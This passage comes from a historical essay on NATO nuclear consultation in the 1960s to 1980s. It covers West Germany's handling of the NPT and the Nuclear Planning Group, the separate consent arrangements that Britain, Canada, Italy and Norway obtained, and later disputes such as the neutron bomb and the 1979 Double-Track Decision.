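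The discussions also changed what the Germans wanted. West Germany had been interested in atomic demolition munitions, but Rogers reported that the Germans became noticeably less interested once they had examined how much of Germany the explosions would destroy. Bonn wanted the munitions less because it disliked these consequences, not because it was resigned. The American refusal to delegate authority in advance may also have reduced German interest, since it made early use unlikely anyway.

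These cases support the view that consultation gave Bonn real influence and taught it about nuclear affairs. Cleveland wrote in 1968 of the "unusual intimacy" with which the NPG dealt with mutual doubts. He represented the government with the most to gain from the group's success, but the German part in the drafting is documented and does not depend on his opinion.

The Germans could see that their influence had limits. Rogers noted that none of the group's studies had shown how NATO could use more than a small fraction of its stockpile without destroying most of Europe. Bonn could not solve that problem by helping to word the guidelines.

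### The treaty that Kiesinger would not sign

The West German government was fighting the NPT while its officials were settling into the NPG. Kiesinger led a coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, with the Social Democrat Brandt as foreign minister. Kiesinger's finance minister, Franz Josef Strauß, reportedly called the treaty a "Versailles" of cosmic proportions, after the 1919 peace treaty that many Germans had regarded as a humiliation.

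The diplomats' objections were more specific. In October 1967 Georg von Lilienfeld, of the West German embassy, brought a list to the State Department (1967) in Washington. The National Security Archive has published the American telegram about the meeting, which gives eight problems that Bonn considered it essential to solve:

1. protection of non-nuclear states against nuclear blackmail
2. a limit on how long the treaty would last
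3. a better balance between the rights and duties of its members
4. the wording of the article on inspections
5. protection of Germany against Soviet defamation
6. the treatment of East Germany, which Bonn did not recognise
7. the standing of the American interpretations of the treaty
8. the defence and unification of Europe

Bonn was no longer asking for the fleet. Only the last problem concerned the possibility of shared nuclear weapons, and those would have belonged to a united Europe that did not exist. Bonn had an ordinary reason to want a time limit on the NPT, because if NATO ended first, West Germany would have renounced nuclear weapons and lost the alliance's protection. German officials had tried and failed to match the NPT's duration to that of the North Atlantic Treaty. The wish for a time limit was therefore not necessarily a hedge towards a German bomb.

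Bonn also wanted to be sure that the treaty would not take away what it already had. The first Soviet draft, in September 1965, would have banned the existing arrangements under which allies delivered American weapons. Washington rejected this, and the final text left "control" and other important terms undefined. The Americans then told their allies that they read the treaty as permitting everything NATO was doing. In February 1968 Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, assured an envoy of Kiesinger that the Soviets had tried to get rid of the nuclear committee and the dual key, and that Washington would not accept this.

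The interpretations were not part of the treaty, however, and Moscow had neither confirmed nor contested them in public. German officials therefore asked the Americans to repeat them at every opportunity. Lutsch describes the Americans' growing annoyance but thinks it is a mistake to attribute the requests to nerves or legalism, because each repetition made the interpretations politically harder to abandon.

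This persistence shows that the NPG and the dual key mattered to Bonn, but not that Bonn found them sufficient. A government with no better option might defend what it had left just as stubbornly.

The most revealing document on how German officials felt about the treaty itself is a secret telegram that was not written for Americans to read. After the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, Kiesinger asked the foreign ministry what would happen if West Germany did not sign. Wilhelm Grewe, the ambassador to NATO, replied on 5 September. Grewe (1968), in *Consequences of a potential German non-signing of the NP Treaty*, recalled that Germany and Italy had stalled and sought changes until they "finally accepted the pressure exerted upon them". He wrote that at the decisive moments, above all in December 1966, Washington had suspended consultation and presented its allies with what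 it had already settled with Moscow, and that on critical issues it had cared more about Soviet wishes than about theirs.

Grewe thought that NATO and the treaty were incompatible in the long run. From 1960 to 1965, the Americans had explained why the alliance needed nuclear sharing, and then they had suddenly stopped. He believed the alliance would gain if the treaty failed. If it failed because Germany had not signed, Germany would face a severe test, but could survive it within NATO by choosing the right moment and arguing well. He saw no compelling reason to sign soon, and hoped that a Republican victory in the American election might change the situation.

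Grewe's telegram is strong evidence for submission, since he had no need to flatter or frighten his own ministry. But he was a committed opponent of the treaty, and he was complaining about how Washington had negotiated it, not about the NPG's daily work. He also believed that Bonn could refuse and get away with it, which is hard to square with the claim that it had no choice. Grewe also wrote that German criticism had nothing to do with a desire for national nuclear weapons, but he offered this as an effective argument to use on the allies, so it reveals little about German intentions either way.

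Johnson sent Kiesinger the letter on selective release four days later. The timing is probably a coincidence, because the negotiators had settled most of the letter's contents in March, before the invasion. The letter gave Bonn part of what it had asked for on the use of nuclear weapons in Germany, at a time when its ambassador felt that the Americans had bypassed Bonn on the treaty.

### Brandt's signature and the years after it

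Kiesinger never approved the treaty. Brandt became chancellor in October 1969, in a coalition with the liberal Free Democrats, and West Germany signed it on 28 November.

The new West German government did not share its predecessor's reluctance about the treaty, but it had the same questions and wanted reassurance before signing. *Telegram 14146 From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State* contains the talking points its delegation took to the Nixon administration in Washington. According to these, Bonn was making a final appraisal of the treaty with a view to signing, and would decide soon if the two governments could settle the points that the previous cabinet had left open. When it signed, the government declared publicly that it still regarded German security as dependent on American nuclear protection. Two weeks later, Schmidt said it was of "decisive importance" that the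 treaty should not obstruct NATO's nuclear arrangements.

West Germany apparently needed less reassurance about the letters of September 1968 than Britain did about its own understandings with the United States. British prime ministers habitually asked each new president to renew those understandings. The National Security Archive reports that the Nixon administration saw no need to raise the matter with the Germans but was willing to reaffirm the arrangement if they asked.

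The treaty took effect for West Germany only in 1975, and by then the mood had changed a good deal. Lutsch draws on a December 1972 report from the American embassy in Bonn to Rogers for the perception that West Germany was "fully satisfied" with its position in nuclear affairs and its ability to make its views heard. He attributes this to the combination of all the arrangements, especially the NPG's exclusive membership.

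This report is the most direct documentary evidence that Bonn was satisfied, but it is American, and American diplomats had wanted this result since before the group existed. Still, by 1972 Bonn was also no longer acting dissatisfied. It had stopped asking for a fleet, signed the treaty, and won a limited veto over its own forces' weapons. Lutsch cautions that, having accepted non-nuclear status in a treaty, Bonn was less willing than ever to see its position in nuclear matters get worse. It was satisfied with the arrangement as it stood and intended to hold Washington to it, as it did in the missile disputes later in the decade.

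### Whether Washington forced the outcome

Historians and political scientists disagree about how West Germany reached this point. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, uses the German case from 1954 to 1969 to argue that security guarantees alone may not stop an ally from seeking the bomb, and that the protector may also have to threaten to abandon the ally.

Miller (2016) sets out the reasoning in *Article Review 50*. An ally in danger can never be sure that its protector will keep its word, so it will be interested in nuclear weapons of its own however good the guarantee looks now. To stop the ally, the protector has to threaten to leave if it goes ahead and promise to stay if it gives up. How well the threat works depends on how much the ally needs the protector's forces. By Gerzhoy's count, twelve of twenty-seven American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons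 during the Cold War despite American protection. West Germany was among them, although it hosted hundreds of thousands of American troops and a large stock of American nuclear weapons.

If this is right, German restraint is rather weak evidence about the merits of consultation. Lutsch thinks it is wrong, and names Gerzhoy's article among those that lack unequivocal evidence. In his account, no West German government intended to build nuclear weapons. German leaders thought that building them to escape the Soviet threat and their dependence on the United States would be suicidal, and preferred to improve their position step by step within NATO. He calls this a limited nuclear revisionism. The NPT then put into law a status that West Germany already had.

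The two scholars disagree most sharply about whether Bonn wanted a bomb of its own. Lutsch bases his answer largely on his doctoral research, which covers 1962 to 1979. Miller finds Gerzhoy's evidence of German interest convincing, but two of the historians Gerzhoy builds on wrote mainly about Konrad Adenauer's time in office, which ended in 1963. For the decade after 1965, Lutsch's account fits the documents better. Officials kept a European option alive and argued about the treaty's duration, but neither amounted to a national weapons programme or a plan for one. They asked Washington first for a share in a fleet, then for a veto on their own territory, and then for repeated assurances about existing arrangements.

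Miller points to evidence that consultation was not an easy substitute for the Multilateral Force. In his summary of Gerzhoy's case, abandoning the force weakened American assurances so much that Bonn began to consider nuclear weapons again. Miller takes this as a sign that some form of shared control had been a crucial part of the assurance, and notes that Gerzhoy leaves unclear how many troops, or what kind of consultation, would have been enough. Even on the coercion theory, then, consultation mattered because it was one of the things Washington offered in return for compliance.

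Even if Lutsch is right about the bomb, West Germany may still have been under pressure when Washington imposed the NPT and withdrew the fleet, and Grewe's telegram is good evidence that his side felt it. Dependence could create much of that pressure without an open threat. Badalassi and Gloriant observe that the lack of a national deterrent and the division of the country reinforced the West German sense of depending on others for survival. The 1966 quarrel over offset payments was about money, but a chancellor haggling over the cost of American troops already knew that his country relied on them for its defence. Alexander Lanoszka, a political scientist, studied West Germany from 1954 to 1970. According to *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka's Atomic Assurance*, a review from HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, he finds that economic or technological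 reliance on the protector worked better than coercion, and that the protector's conventional forces on the spot were crucial for reassurance.

But the change of government, not pressure or dependence, explains the date of the signature. West Germany depended on American troops as much in September 1969, when Kiesinger still had not signed, as in November, when Brandt did. Brandt had been pressing for better relations with the communist East since at least 1964, and the Soviet Union had made clear that it was only interested in an NPT that West Germany signed. Signing was a concession to Moscow and Washington for both chancellors, but for Brandt it also removed an obstacle to better relations with the East. The new coalition still kept the German part in delivering American nuclear weapons within NATO, over opposition from the Free Democrats, and Schmidt defended it in much the same terms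 as his predecessors.

Bonn's attitude therefore varied with what was at stake. It submitted to the loss of the fleet. Kiesinger resisted the treaty, and his successor signed it for reasons of his own. In the NPG, Bonn first asked for a veto, then accepted consultation after winning part of the veto and a role in writing policy. This acceptance was partly a real preference, since German officials did not want every ally to have a veto, though their request of November 1967 shows that they would have liked one for themselves.

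We cannot tell from the record whether Bonn would have stayed content if something better had come along, because nothing did. France was no substitute for the United States. Badalassi and Gloriant describe nuclear questions between Bonn and Paris as taboo once France had left NATO's integrated command and West Germany had drawn closer to Washington and London. The Republican victory that Grewe had hoped for came in November 1968 but did not bring the fleet back. The invasion of Czechoslovakia gave Bonn a pretext to refuse the NPT, but refusing would only have kept it free to accept an arrangement that no one was offering. When the American embassy reported in 1972 that the Germans were fully satisfied, Bonn had gone six years without a better offer.

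## Allies that asked for more than consultation

Other allies besides West Germany wanted a say over American weapons on their territory. Britain and Canada were asking for one by the early 1950s, and Italy and Norway followed around 1960. Each negotiated separately, and some got promises that the United States never gave to NATO as a whole.

### Britain's joint decision

The British request began with the Korean War. On 30 November 1950, President Harry Truman said at a press conference that his government had always been considering using nuclear weapons in Korea. The prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington the following week. According to the National Security Archive, Truman promised to consult London before any use of the bomb, unless the United States itself was attacked. He refused to put this in writing, and the communiqué referred only to keeping the British informed.

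Britain had more success when it limited its request to strikes from British soil. The United States had bombers at seven air bases in Britain, and Truman's administration felt unable to refuse its host. In January 1952 the two governments agreed that using the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision" in the light of "the circumstances prevailing at the time".

The second phrase was an escape clause. American presidents accepted no British veto if they thought they had to retaliate quickly against a sudden attack. Britain could therefore expect to give or withhold consent in a crisis that developed slowly, but perhaps not in a surprise attack. The Athens Guidelines later made a similar distinction for the whole alliance, but they offered only consultation, even when there was time.

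In June 1958 Robert Murphy, an American diplomat, and Patrick Dean, a British one, worked out how their governments would reach a joint decision. If circumstances allowed, the president and the prime minister would confer by telephone. If radar gave only short warning of an attack, commanders could send their bombers into the air at once, but the aircraft would turn back at a set line unless they received definite orders to continue. A year later the two governments extended the procedure to tactical bombers under SACEUR. The British wanted to keep him from using nuclear weapons without authority, so on short warning the head of the Royal Air Force, not SACEUR, would order its tactical bombers to immediate readiness. In 1967 the West German government raised much the same worry about its own forces.

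The terms depended on the people who had agreed to them, so the British asked for them again after every change of leader. Dwight Eisenhower confirmed the statement about the bases in 1953 but refused to repeat Truman's personal promise to Attlee. Renewal was routine from John F. Kennedy onwards. The British also asked for changes when the Americans brought in new weapons, such as the submarine missiles at Holy Loch in Scotland and nuclear depth bombs in Bermuda, and as far as anyone knows presidents always agreed. In April 1974 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger renewed the understandings orally with the British cabinet secretary, with letters to follow.

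Richard Breithut, a State Department official, thought in 1958 that Britain kept asking for more than consultation because it feared the United States might come to its defence too late, or might drag it into a war the Americans had started. Britain shared these two fears with the junior allies even though it had its own nuclear weapons.

Britain wanted a right of consent from Washington but did not offer its allies the same right over British weapons. In 1961 it had the joint decision reworded to exclude British bombers carrying British bombs. In 1971, according to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, it promised to consult the West German chancellor before releasing British nuclear weapons stored in Germany, but not to obtain his agreement. Britain's view of whether consultation was enough seems to have depended on who held the warheads.

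### Canada's bases

In the summer of 1950, the United States began deploying nuclear weapons at Goose Bay, an air base it leased from Canada, before the two governments had any arrangement for consulting about them. After Attlee's visit, the State Department offered Canada the same loose assurance Britain had received. Canada's senior foreign ministry official, A. D. P. Heeney, told his prime minister in January 1951 that American law kept Washington from promising to consult anyone. He thought Canada needed a firmer commitment before it gave American bombers access to its bases for nuclear strikes.

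In the talks that followed, the Canadians asked for different terms depending on how a war began. If the Soviet Union attacked North America or another NATO member, the Americans could use the bases without consulting or even notifying Canada. But Canadian officials had strong reservations about giving advance permission for a war that began with an attack on American forces elsewhere. They feared that if the United States used nuclear weapons in Asia, the conflict would grow into a world war.

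American officials wanted to avoid having to ask, so they suggested that the two governments regularly discuss situations that might lead to nuclear use. Each would then know the other's views beforehand. These talks would be "informal and exploratory", and the United States would only "hope" for agreement. In 1952, however, Truman's administration gave Canada the same wording on joint decisions that it gave Britain.

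The next quarrel was over weapons for shooting down bombers. In the late 1950s Washington agreed that the US Air Force would need high-level Canadian approval to fire the Genie, a nuclear air-defence missile, over Canada. But since Eisenhower's time presidents had authorised commanders in advance to use such weapons in an emergency, which left the agreement with little effect. In July 1965 Canadian officials learned that the Americans had moved nuclear weapons for their fighters to Goose Bay, although Washington had earlier claimed to have no immediate plans to.

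That September Lester Pearson, by then prime minister, and Lyndon Johnson settled the terms. They would consult before declaring the highest state of alert, and that declaration would authorise the joint American-Canadian air defence command to use its nuclear weapons. In "emergency circumstances" the commander could use them without waiting. Pearson's officials had learned of the secret American authority and copied it so that the two sets of orders would match. Pearson, who as a minister in 1954 had proposed "No annihilation without consultation", accepted nuclear use over Canada without consultation, at least against bombers already on their way.

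### How Italy got consent in writing

At first, Italy asked for very little. The National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I* describes the Italian and West German governments of the 1950s as "remarkably compliant". They did not object to American nuclear weapons on their soil or ask when or how the United States might use them.

In 1958 the Italian government agreed to take 30 Jupiters, ballistic missiles that could reach the Soviet Union. Both houses of parliament debated the missiles for days in April 1959, and Socialists and Communists asked who would have authority to fire them. The government replied that its consent would be necessary but refused to show the Senate its agreement with the Americans, according to De Andreis in *The Nuclear Debate in Italy*. The Jupiters were under a dual key, so the reply was accurate, though incomplete.

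By 1961 Rome wanted the same right over the other American nuclear weapons in Italy. In July the State Department (1961) told its embassy to resist, because no other agreement on storing nuclear weapons contained such a clause and other NATO members might ask for the same treatment if they heard of it. The department was also concerned that written promises might lead to requests for physical controls to enforce them, which could slow NATO's forces in an emergency. The embassy was to argue that Italy already had a real voice through NATO's procedures. This argument was weak because the Athens Guidelines were still ten months away and NATO had no agreed procedure for deciding on nuclear use.

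The Italians also wanted a say in how many weapons the Americans stored in Italy, a question they thought no sovereign state could ignore. In September the American ambassador, Frederick Reinhardt, warned Washington that its arguments were not convincing them. In a telegram published by the National Security Archive, he wrote that the refusals had even made them suspect that the United States meant to store more weapons than Italy's defence required. He noted that Italy had been very cooperative so far and had let the Americans keep nuclear weapons at the Aviano air base without even informal approval. But the draft agreement gave Italy a say over where the weapons were stored, so an uneasy Italian government could limit their number by restricting storage space.

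Reinhardt agreed with General Lauris Norstad, then NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe, that the Americans could not legitimately deny the request for consent. But Norstad would have preferred to promise "consultation" instead of "agreement".

Italy and the United States exchanged notes on 13 January 1962 providing that any decision to use the weapons would be taken "only in agreement with the Governments of Italy and the United States". The State Department's *Transmitting Documents Constituting Military Atomic Stockpile and "Consent" Agreements* (1962) contains the text. Italy got a weaker commitment on the number of weapons, since the Americans promised only to arrange with the Italian military how to keep the government informed.

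*No Annihilation Without Representation* treats the concession as covering all nuclear weapons based in Italy. The concession's wording is slightly narrower, referring to weapons stockpiled there for possible use by NATO's nuclear-capable forces under SACEUR. That could include weapons for American as well as Italian units, but would not clearly include any that the United States kept in Italy for purposes outside NATO.

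Under the Italian note, each government would give its agreement "in the light of circumstances at the time" and with regard to its duty under the North Atlantic Treaty to help an ally under attack. Italy's right was firmer on paper than Britain's because this phrase described how the governments would decide whether to consent, while a similar phrase in the British communiqué left it doubtful whether the Americans would always need consent. The reference to the treaty nevertheless discouraged Rome from refusing. Either government could ask for a review if NATO changed its procedures.

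Rome could enforce its right over weapons under a dual key but had only a promise for weapons in American hands. Italian forces guarded the outside of the storage sites and transported the weapons within Italy, but American personnel kept custody.

The right to stop a launch also did not include a say over whether the weapons stayed. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the US embassy in Rome urged the State Department to consult Italy before making a final decision to trade away the Jupiter missiles (State Department, 1962). The missiles left Italy in April 1963.

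Italy then took up its permanent seat in the NPG. De Andreis quotes an assessment that it had formal equality there but not the influence of the other large European members, partly because its defence ministry was weak. If Rome was content by the late 1960s, it may have been because the seat gave Italy the rank it had wanted. Its influence in the committee is an unlikely reason.

### Norway and Denmark

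In March 1960 Norway asked for a rule that the alliance could not use nuclear weapons against targets in Norway or its waters without the Norwegian government's approval. Norstad replied within weeks that a NATO commander would obtain approval from the national authorities beforehand "to the maximum practicable extent". This went further than consultation, but it left the commander to judge whether seeking approval was practicable.

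Eighteen months later the same general thought Italy's request too reasonable to refuse. Italy could cite its existing agreement on the Jupiters, and it could restrict its storage sites. Norway had much less to withhold, because it stored no American nuclear weapons and its request concerned where they would explode. The "special weight" formula of 1968 took account of countries in Norway's position but gave them no right of approval either.

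Some members of the Danish government did not want a veto. In the mid-1950s they thought that taking part in nuclear decisions was a considerable responsibility, and that voters would press them to say no if they knew Denmark had a say. A government known to have a veto has to justify to its voters each decision not to use it, whereas one that Washington merely informs can say that the decision was not its own. Denmark's reluctance predates the NPG by about ten years, so satisfaction with the committee cannot explain it.

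### Why Washington kept the terms secret

The Americans feared that each concession would become a precedent. Dulles and Eisenhower raised this concern about Britain in 1953, and the telegram on Italy repeated it in 1961. There were also military reasons for some of the secrecy. In 1960 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wanted to publish the terms for the submarines at Holy Loch, but the Pentagon objected, and he had to rely on what he called a "gentleman's agreement".

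The Dutch were not told about a British-American understanding that covered nuclear weapons for their own aircraft. In the mid-1960s the United States planned to store nuclear depth charges at a British air base for the Dutch navy to use against submarines. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, asked President Johnson in August 1965 to bring them under the joint decision, and Johnson agreed in November. The Americans could not release the depth charges to the Dutch unless London consented, and Dutch airmen would still have had to drop them. State Department officials accepted that the Dutch would have to learn something about the conditions of storage, but advised that "the less said the better" and that the Netherlands should not be told about the personal understanding between president and prime minister.

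This secrecy makes it harder to treat an ally's silence as evidence of satisfaction. The phrase "joint decision" had been public since 1952, so other governments knew that Britain had some special right. They could not know how detailed the understandings had become or cite them in their own negotiations. An ally that never asked for a right of consent may not have wanted one, or may not have known that Washington would grant it.

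### The dispute over a common procedure

A procedure for the whole alliance would have given every member something to rely on without a private arrangement. In the summer of 1968 NATO's secretary general, Manlio Brosio, had his staff send governments a questionnaire about how they would consult on nuclear use. Its main questions were:

- Who would make the final decision?
- Could a member government start the consultation, or only a commander such as SACEUR?
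- Should the allies seek a "convergency of judgment" on the timing, place, type and number of weapons?
- Who would pass the result to the nuclear powers, and would those powers report back what they had decided?

The Netherlands and Italy were among the countries that saw a chance to gain a greater say. When the ambassadors to the NPG compared answers on 17 December, every government except the American, which had not replied, left the final decision to the nuclear power. But they wanted the Council or the Defence Planning Committee to consult on requests from commanders or proposals from member governments, and the secretary general to report the outcome.

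Letting governments make proposals mattered most to an ally that feared the Americans would hold back. Such an ally could have proposed using nuclear weapons even if SACEUR had not requested it. It still could not have initiated their use, since Washington could refuse, but Washington would have had to hear its case first.

The American ambassador, Harlan Cleveland, replied in January 1969 that the proposals did not "correspond to the real world". He thought the idea of using nuclear weapons would occur to everyone concerned at the same time in a crisis, so he saw little point in prescribing how a request should move up from one level to the next. He preferred to make nuclear consultation part of NATO's general procedures for crises.

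Brosio raised the matter with the new American defense secretary, Melvin Laird, in February. He said it was very important to agree in advance on a plausible method for hearing every country, especially the smallest. Laird answered that detailed procedures might paralyze the decision-maker, meaning the United States, and that the Soviets might then doubt that NATO could act and be tempted to test it.

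Laird's reasoning works better against a veto than against what most of the allies had proposed. Their proposals left the decision to the nuclear power, so a president could have heard the allies and used nuclear weapons anyway. But if he had skipped a formal consultation procedure in an emergency, the allies could have accused him of breaking an agreement just when he needed their forces.

Canada and Britain proposed the Council veto that the Americans rejected. Both countries already had bilateral terms with Washington, but those terms covered only weapons on or over their own territory, and a nuclear war that began elsewhere could still have reached them.

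The Americans offered a looser arrangement. Commanders would notify governments of a request, the governments would give their views to the nuclear powers, and the nuclear powers would announce their decision. The allies would give their views one by one, without necessarily forming a collective view. Rumsfeld made this explicit in May 1974, when he denied that consultation aimed at a collective view. This ruled out the "convergency of judgment" that Brosio had raised in his questionnaire six years before. Rumsfeld was then ambassador to NATO, although *No Annihilation Without Representation* calls him defense secretary, which he became the following year.

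### What the bilateral terms explain

The five cases compare as follows:

| Ally | What it asked for | What it got | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, as a host | Consent to strikes from its bases | "Joint decision" from 1952, subject to circumstances | Renewed and widened the terms; its representatives also backed a Council veto |
| Canada | A firmer promise than being kept informed | The British wording in 1952; terms for air-defence weapons in 1965, with an emergency exception | Its representatives backed a Council veto |
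| Italy | Consent to the use of all American nuclear weapons on its soil | Written consent over NATO's stockpile there in 1962 | Took a permanent NPG seat and sought a larger voice in 1968 |
| Norway | Approval of strikes on its territory | Prior approval where practicable | Continued to store no American nuclear weapons |
| Denmark | Little, since some in government feared the responsibility | No separate right of approval | Continued to store no American nuclear weapons |

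The NPG alone cannot explain why Britain, Canada and Italy acquiesced, although those who argue that consultation sufficed attribute the allies' acquiescence to the NPG and the dual key. These three had obtained promises of consent before the NPG existed, whereas the letters that West Germany received in 1968 promised mainly consultation. They could accept a committee without a veto partly because they had already secured some right to refuse where they felt most exposed.

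The promises to consult might have failed in a war, because they made exceptions for emergencies and commanders had advance authority to use nuclear weapons. But governments' acquiescence in peacetime depended on how much they trusted the promises. Britain kept renewing its terms for more than twenty years, which suggests that it valued them. Canada signed even though it knew about the emergency authority.

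However, bilateral consent cannot explain why Norway stayed in the alliance after it asked for a right of approval and received only a promise, which a commander could set aside.

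## What consultation changed when allies and Washington disagreed

No war ever tested what the United States had promised its allies about nuclear use, but the allies and Washington disagreed several times between 1969 and 1989 about doctrine, treaties and which weapons to put in Europe. These peacetime disputes give a better idea of what consultation was worth.

An ally could influence Washington in two ways. In a forum such as the Nuclear Planning Group, it could try to persuade the Americans or draft a policy they would accept. If it was asked to host a weapon, it could also refuse or set conditions. Neither counts as influence if the Americans would have done the same thing anyway.

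### The 1969 guidelines on first use

The Europeans who pressed the NPG for guidelines saw a first nuclear strike mainly as a warning that the war might spread to the superpowers' own territory. The Americans worried more about how the Soviet Union would respond. In October 1968 they gave the group a paper on demonstrative use, meaning a shot into the air or at an unpopulated area. They argued that the attacker might retaliate anyway, and that the shot would deter less if it was obviously just a demonstration. Rogers told Nixon that the other members accepted the point but still tended to think that using a few weapons was safer than using many. The group generally agreed that NATO should have the option of a demonstration, provided it was against a real target.

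British and German officials were by then drafting the guidelines. In London in May 1969, the defence ministers welcomed their progress and asked for more work, according to Hansard's *North Atlantic Treaty Organisation*. In the text that NATO adopted later that year, the main purpose of first use was to signal the alliance's resolve. *No Annihilation Without Representation* shows that this raised a further question, which the NPG began to study in 1974, about what NATO should tell the enemy and when. A message sent before NATO had decided to fire would amount to an ultimatum, while one sent afterwards would only explain a strike that was coming anyway. Either might prompt the enemy to strike first.

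The Europeans changed the policy through the forum. Left alone, Washington would probably have kept studying the question, since it had urged caution about adopting any policy. But Rogers expected to disagree with the drafters only on degree and emphasis, so they had little resistance to overcome.

Denis Healey told the House of Commons that May that the NPG had "done more to deal with the serious problems of nuclear control" than anything before it (Hansard, 1969). His assessment was generous, because the guidelines left Washington in control of a first strike.

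American thinking also changed less than the text did. *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision*, a historical article, quotes a March 1978 memorandum by Kevin Tebbit, a British defence official. He noted that some in the American defence establishment still saw nuclear weapons in Europe as a means of settling a battle there, not as political signals. Binnendijk writes in *NATO's nuclear modernization dilemma* that by 1986, when NATO produced new guidelines, the alliance had accepted the traditional American view that a strike had to be militarily effective to send a credible signal.

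### The 1973 agreement with Moscow

On 22 June 1973 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War. They promised to act to avert nuclear war, and to consult each other urgently if one threatened. NATO relied on the threat to use nuclear weapons first if it could not stop a conventional attack. The allies therefore had an interest in what the Americans were promising.

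Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, negotiated the agreement in secret. He brought in a British diplomat, Thomas Brimelow, who helped turn a Soviet proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union renounce using nuclear weapons against each other into something much vaguer. The final text also preserved each side's obligations to its allies. Most of the other allies learned of the negotiations too late to influence them.

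Britain's part shows that an ally could influence even a superpower agreement if Washington wanted its help. But Kissinger chose the adviser, and the United States had its own reasons to reject the Soviet proposal, which would have undermined NATO's strategy. The NPG, by then more than six years old, gave the other members no access to the talks. They also had nothing to withhold, because the agreement required no bases, launchers or troops from them.

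West German leaders had feared for years that the superpowers would come to terms at West Germany's expense. *The Nuclear Crisis, NATO's Double-Track Decision, and the Peace Movement*, by Becker-Schaum, Gassert and colleagues, describes this as a "lingering nightmare" that Helmut Schmidt shared with Konrad Adenauer and Kurt Georg Kiesinger. Schmidt became chancellor in 1974, and the fear influenced his approach to nuclear questions.

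### The neutron bomb

The neutron bomb was a battlefield weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation, with less blast than other nuclear weapons. Washington wanted it for artillery and for Lance, a short-range missile, mostly to stop Soviet tanks in West Germany. The plan met strong opposition in Europe after it became public in 1977. President Jimmy Carter did not want to produce the weapon unless an ally publicly agreed to take it, but Schmidt did not want to be the one who asked for it.

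On 20 January 1978 Bonn gave the Americans qualified consent to deployment. It wanted them to decide on production themselves and to offer Moscow arms control first, and it did not want to be the only host. In April Carter deferred production.

According to *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision*, Schmidt's government preferred longer-range missiles and found a way to postpone the neutron bomb indefinitely without openly opposing it, while appearing to agree in principle. If so, Bonn's reluctance to host the weapon got it the result it wanted without an outright refusal. Many accounts instead treat the episode as a failure of American leadership, in which Carter abandoned an ally that had taken political risks for him.

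Carter had his own misgivings about the neutron weapon, so Bonn was not solely responsible for his decision to back out. But an unconditional German request would have made backing out much harder. The decision still held in early 1989. By then the United States had deployed about 200 new artillery shells in Europe. It had built both ordinary and neutron versions of the shell but, according to Binnendijk, sent only the ordinary one.

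### How the allies got longer-range missiles

In this dispute the allies wanted more American weapons. In a speech in London in October 1977, Schmidt complained that the American-Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons covered intercontinental missiles but left out those aimed at Europe. The Soviet Union was deploying a new missile of this kind, the SS-20, which had a range of about 5,000 kilometres and no NATO equivalent.

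Most of NATO's battlefield nuclear weapons would explode in the two German states. The Germans argued that if these weapons failed, the American president would have to choose between accepting defeat in Europe and firing strategic missiles, which would invite retaliation against American cities. Klaus Blech, a German diplomat, told American officials in October 1978 that NATO would run out of intermediate options before the Soviet Union did. Schmidt spoke of a "missing link" when he met the American, British and French leaders in January 1979. But Becker-Schaum and colleagues note that Michael Quinlan, a leading British strategist, did not accept that a nuclear war could be confined to Europe.

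Washington was not eager to fill the gap. In June 1977 the American defense secretary, Harold Brown, raised with his British counterpart the possibility of relying on strategic weapons and a few very short-range ones and letting everything in between decline. The matter then went to the High Level Group, a body of senior officials reporting to the NPG. At Los Alamos in February 1978 the group identified a case for more long-range weapons in Europe. A month later Tebbit observed that the Americans were playing down that case and stressing battlefield forces.

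They eventually changed their minds, and on 12 December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles that could reach the Soviet Union. Some were Pershing II ballistic missiles, and the rest were cruise missiles, which fly low like small pilotless aircraft. NATO also offered to negotiate limits on such missiles on both sides, so the policy became known as the Double-Track Decision.

The Americans had been developing both missiles since about 1970, so they did not build them to please Schmidt. Helga Haftendorn, a political scientist, has argued that the decision rested partly on a misunderstanding, because Schmidt was warning about arms control and Carter's government took this as a request for arms. She may be right about the 1977 speech, but in May 1979 Schmidt told an American senator, Joe Biden, that "in the end it will be necessary to acquire some hardware". Blech's argument in 1978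 also implied a need for missiles. Without German and British pressure, Washington would probably have deployed fewer long-range missiles in Europe, or deployed them later. Of all these disputes, this one provides the best evidence that consultation changed an American decision.

Bonn wanted the missiles, but Schmidt said in March 1979 that his country, which had no nuclear weapons of its own, did not want to take the lead, "especially not after our experience with the MLF". The UK Cabinet's *Basing of United States Cruise Missiles* (1983), the minutes of a ministerial meeting, records that his government had also made its acceptance conditional on at least one other European country taking the missiles on similar terms. AICGS's *Promoting Integration and Avoiding Isolation* (2020), from an institute for German-American studies, explains that such conditions reflected a fear of "singularization",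 that is, of West Germany facing a fate that its allies would escape. NATO assigned cruise missiles to Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands as well as West Germany, but it assigned all the Pershing IIs to West Germany.

This condition made Bonn depend on decisions in other capitals, where it had limited influence. In the autumn of 1983, as more than a million West Germans protested against the missiles, Bonn asked for a delay in delivering cruise missiles to Britain. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's file list shows that the British defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, was inclined to agree and the foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, was not. On 6 October Reagan wrote to Margaret Thatcher that he was sensitive to German politics but did not think a delay would help Helmut Kohl's government (Reagan 1983, *President Reagan letter to MT*). The first missiles reached Britain in mid-November,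 about a week before the West German parliament approved deployment.

### Why Britain turned down a second key

The new missiles gave allies that wanted a veto a good opportunity to get one, because the United States needed sites for them and the hosts could have asked for a dual key in return. Britain considered this twice and decided against it both times. A minister told parliament in April 1983 that the government had rejected a dual key when NATO took the deployment decision in December 1979 (Hansard, 1983).

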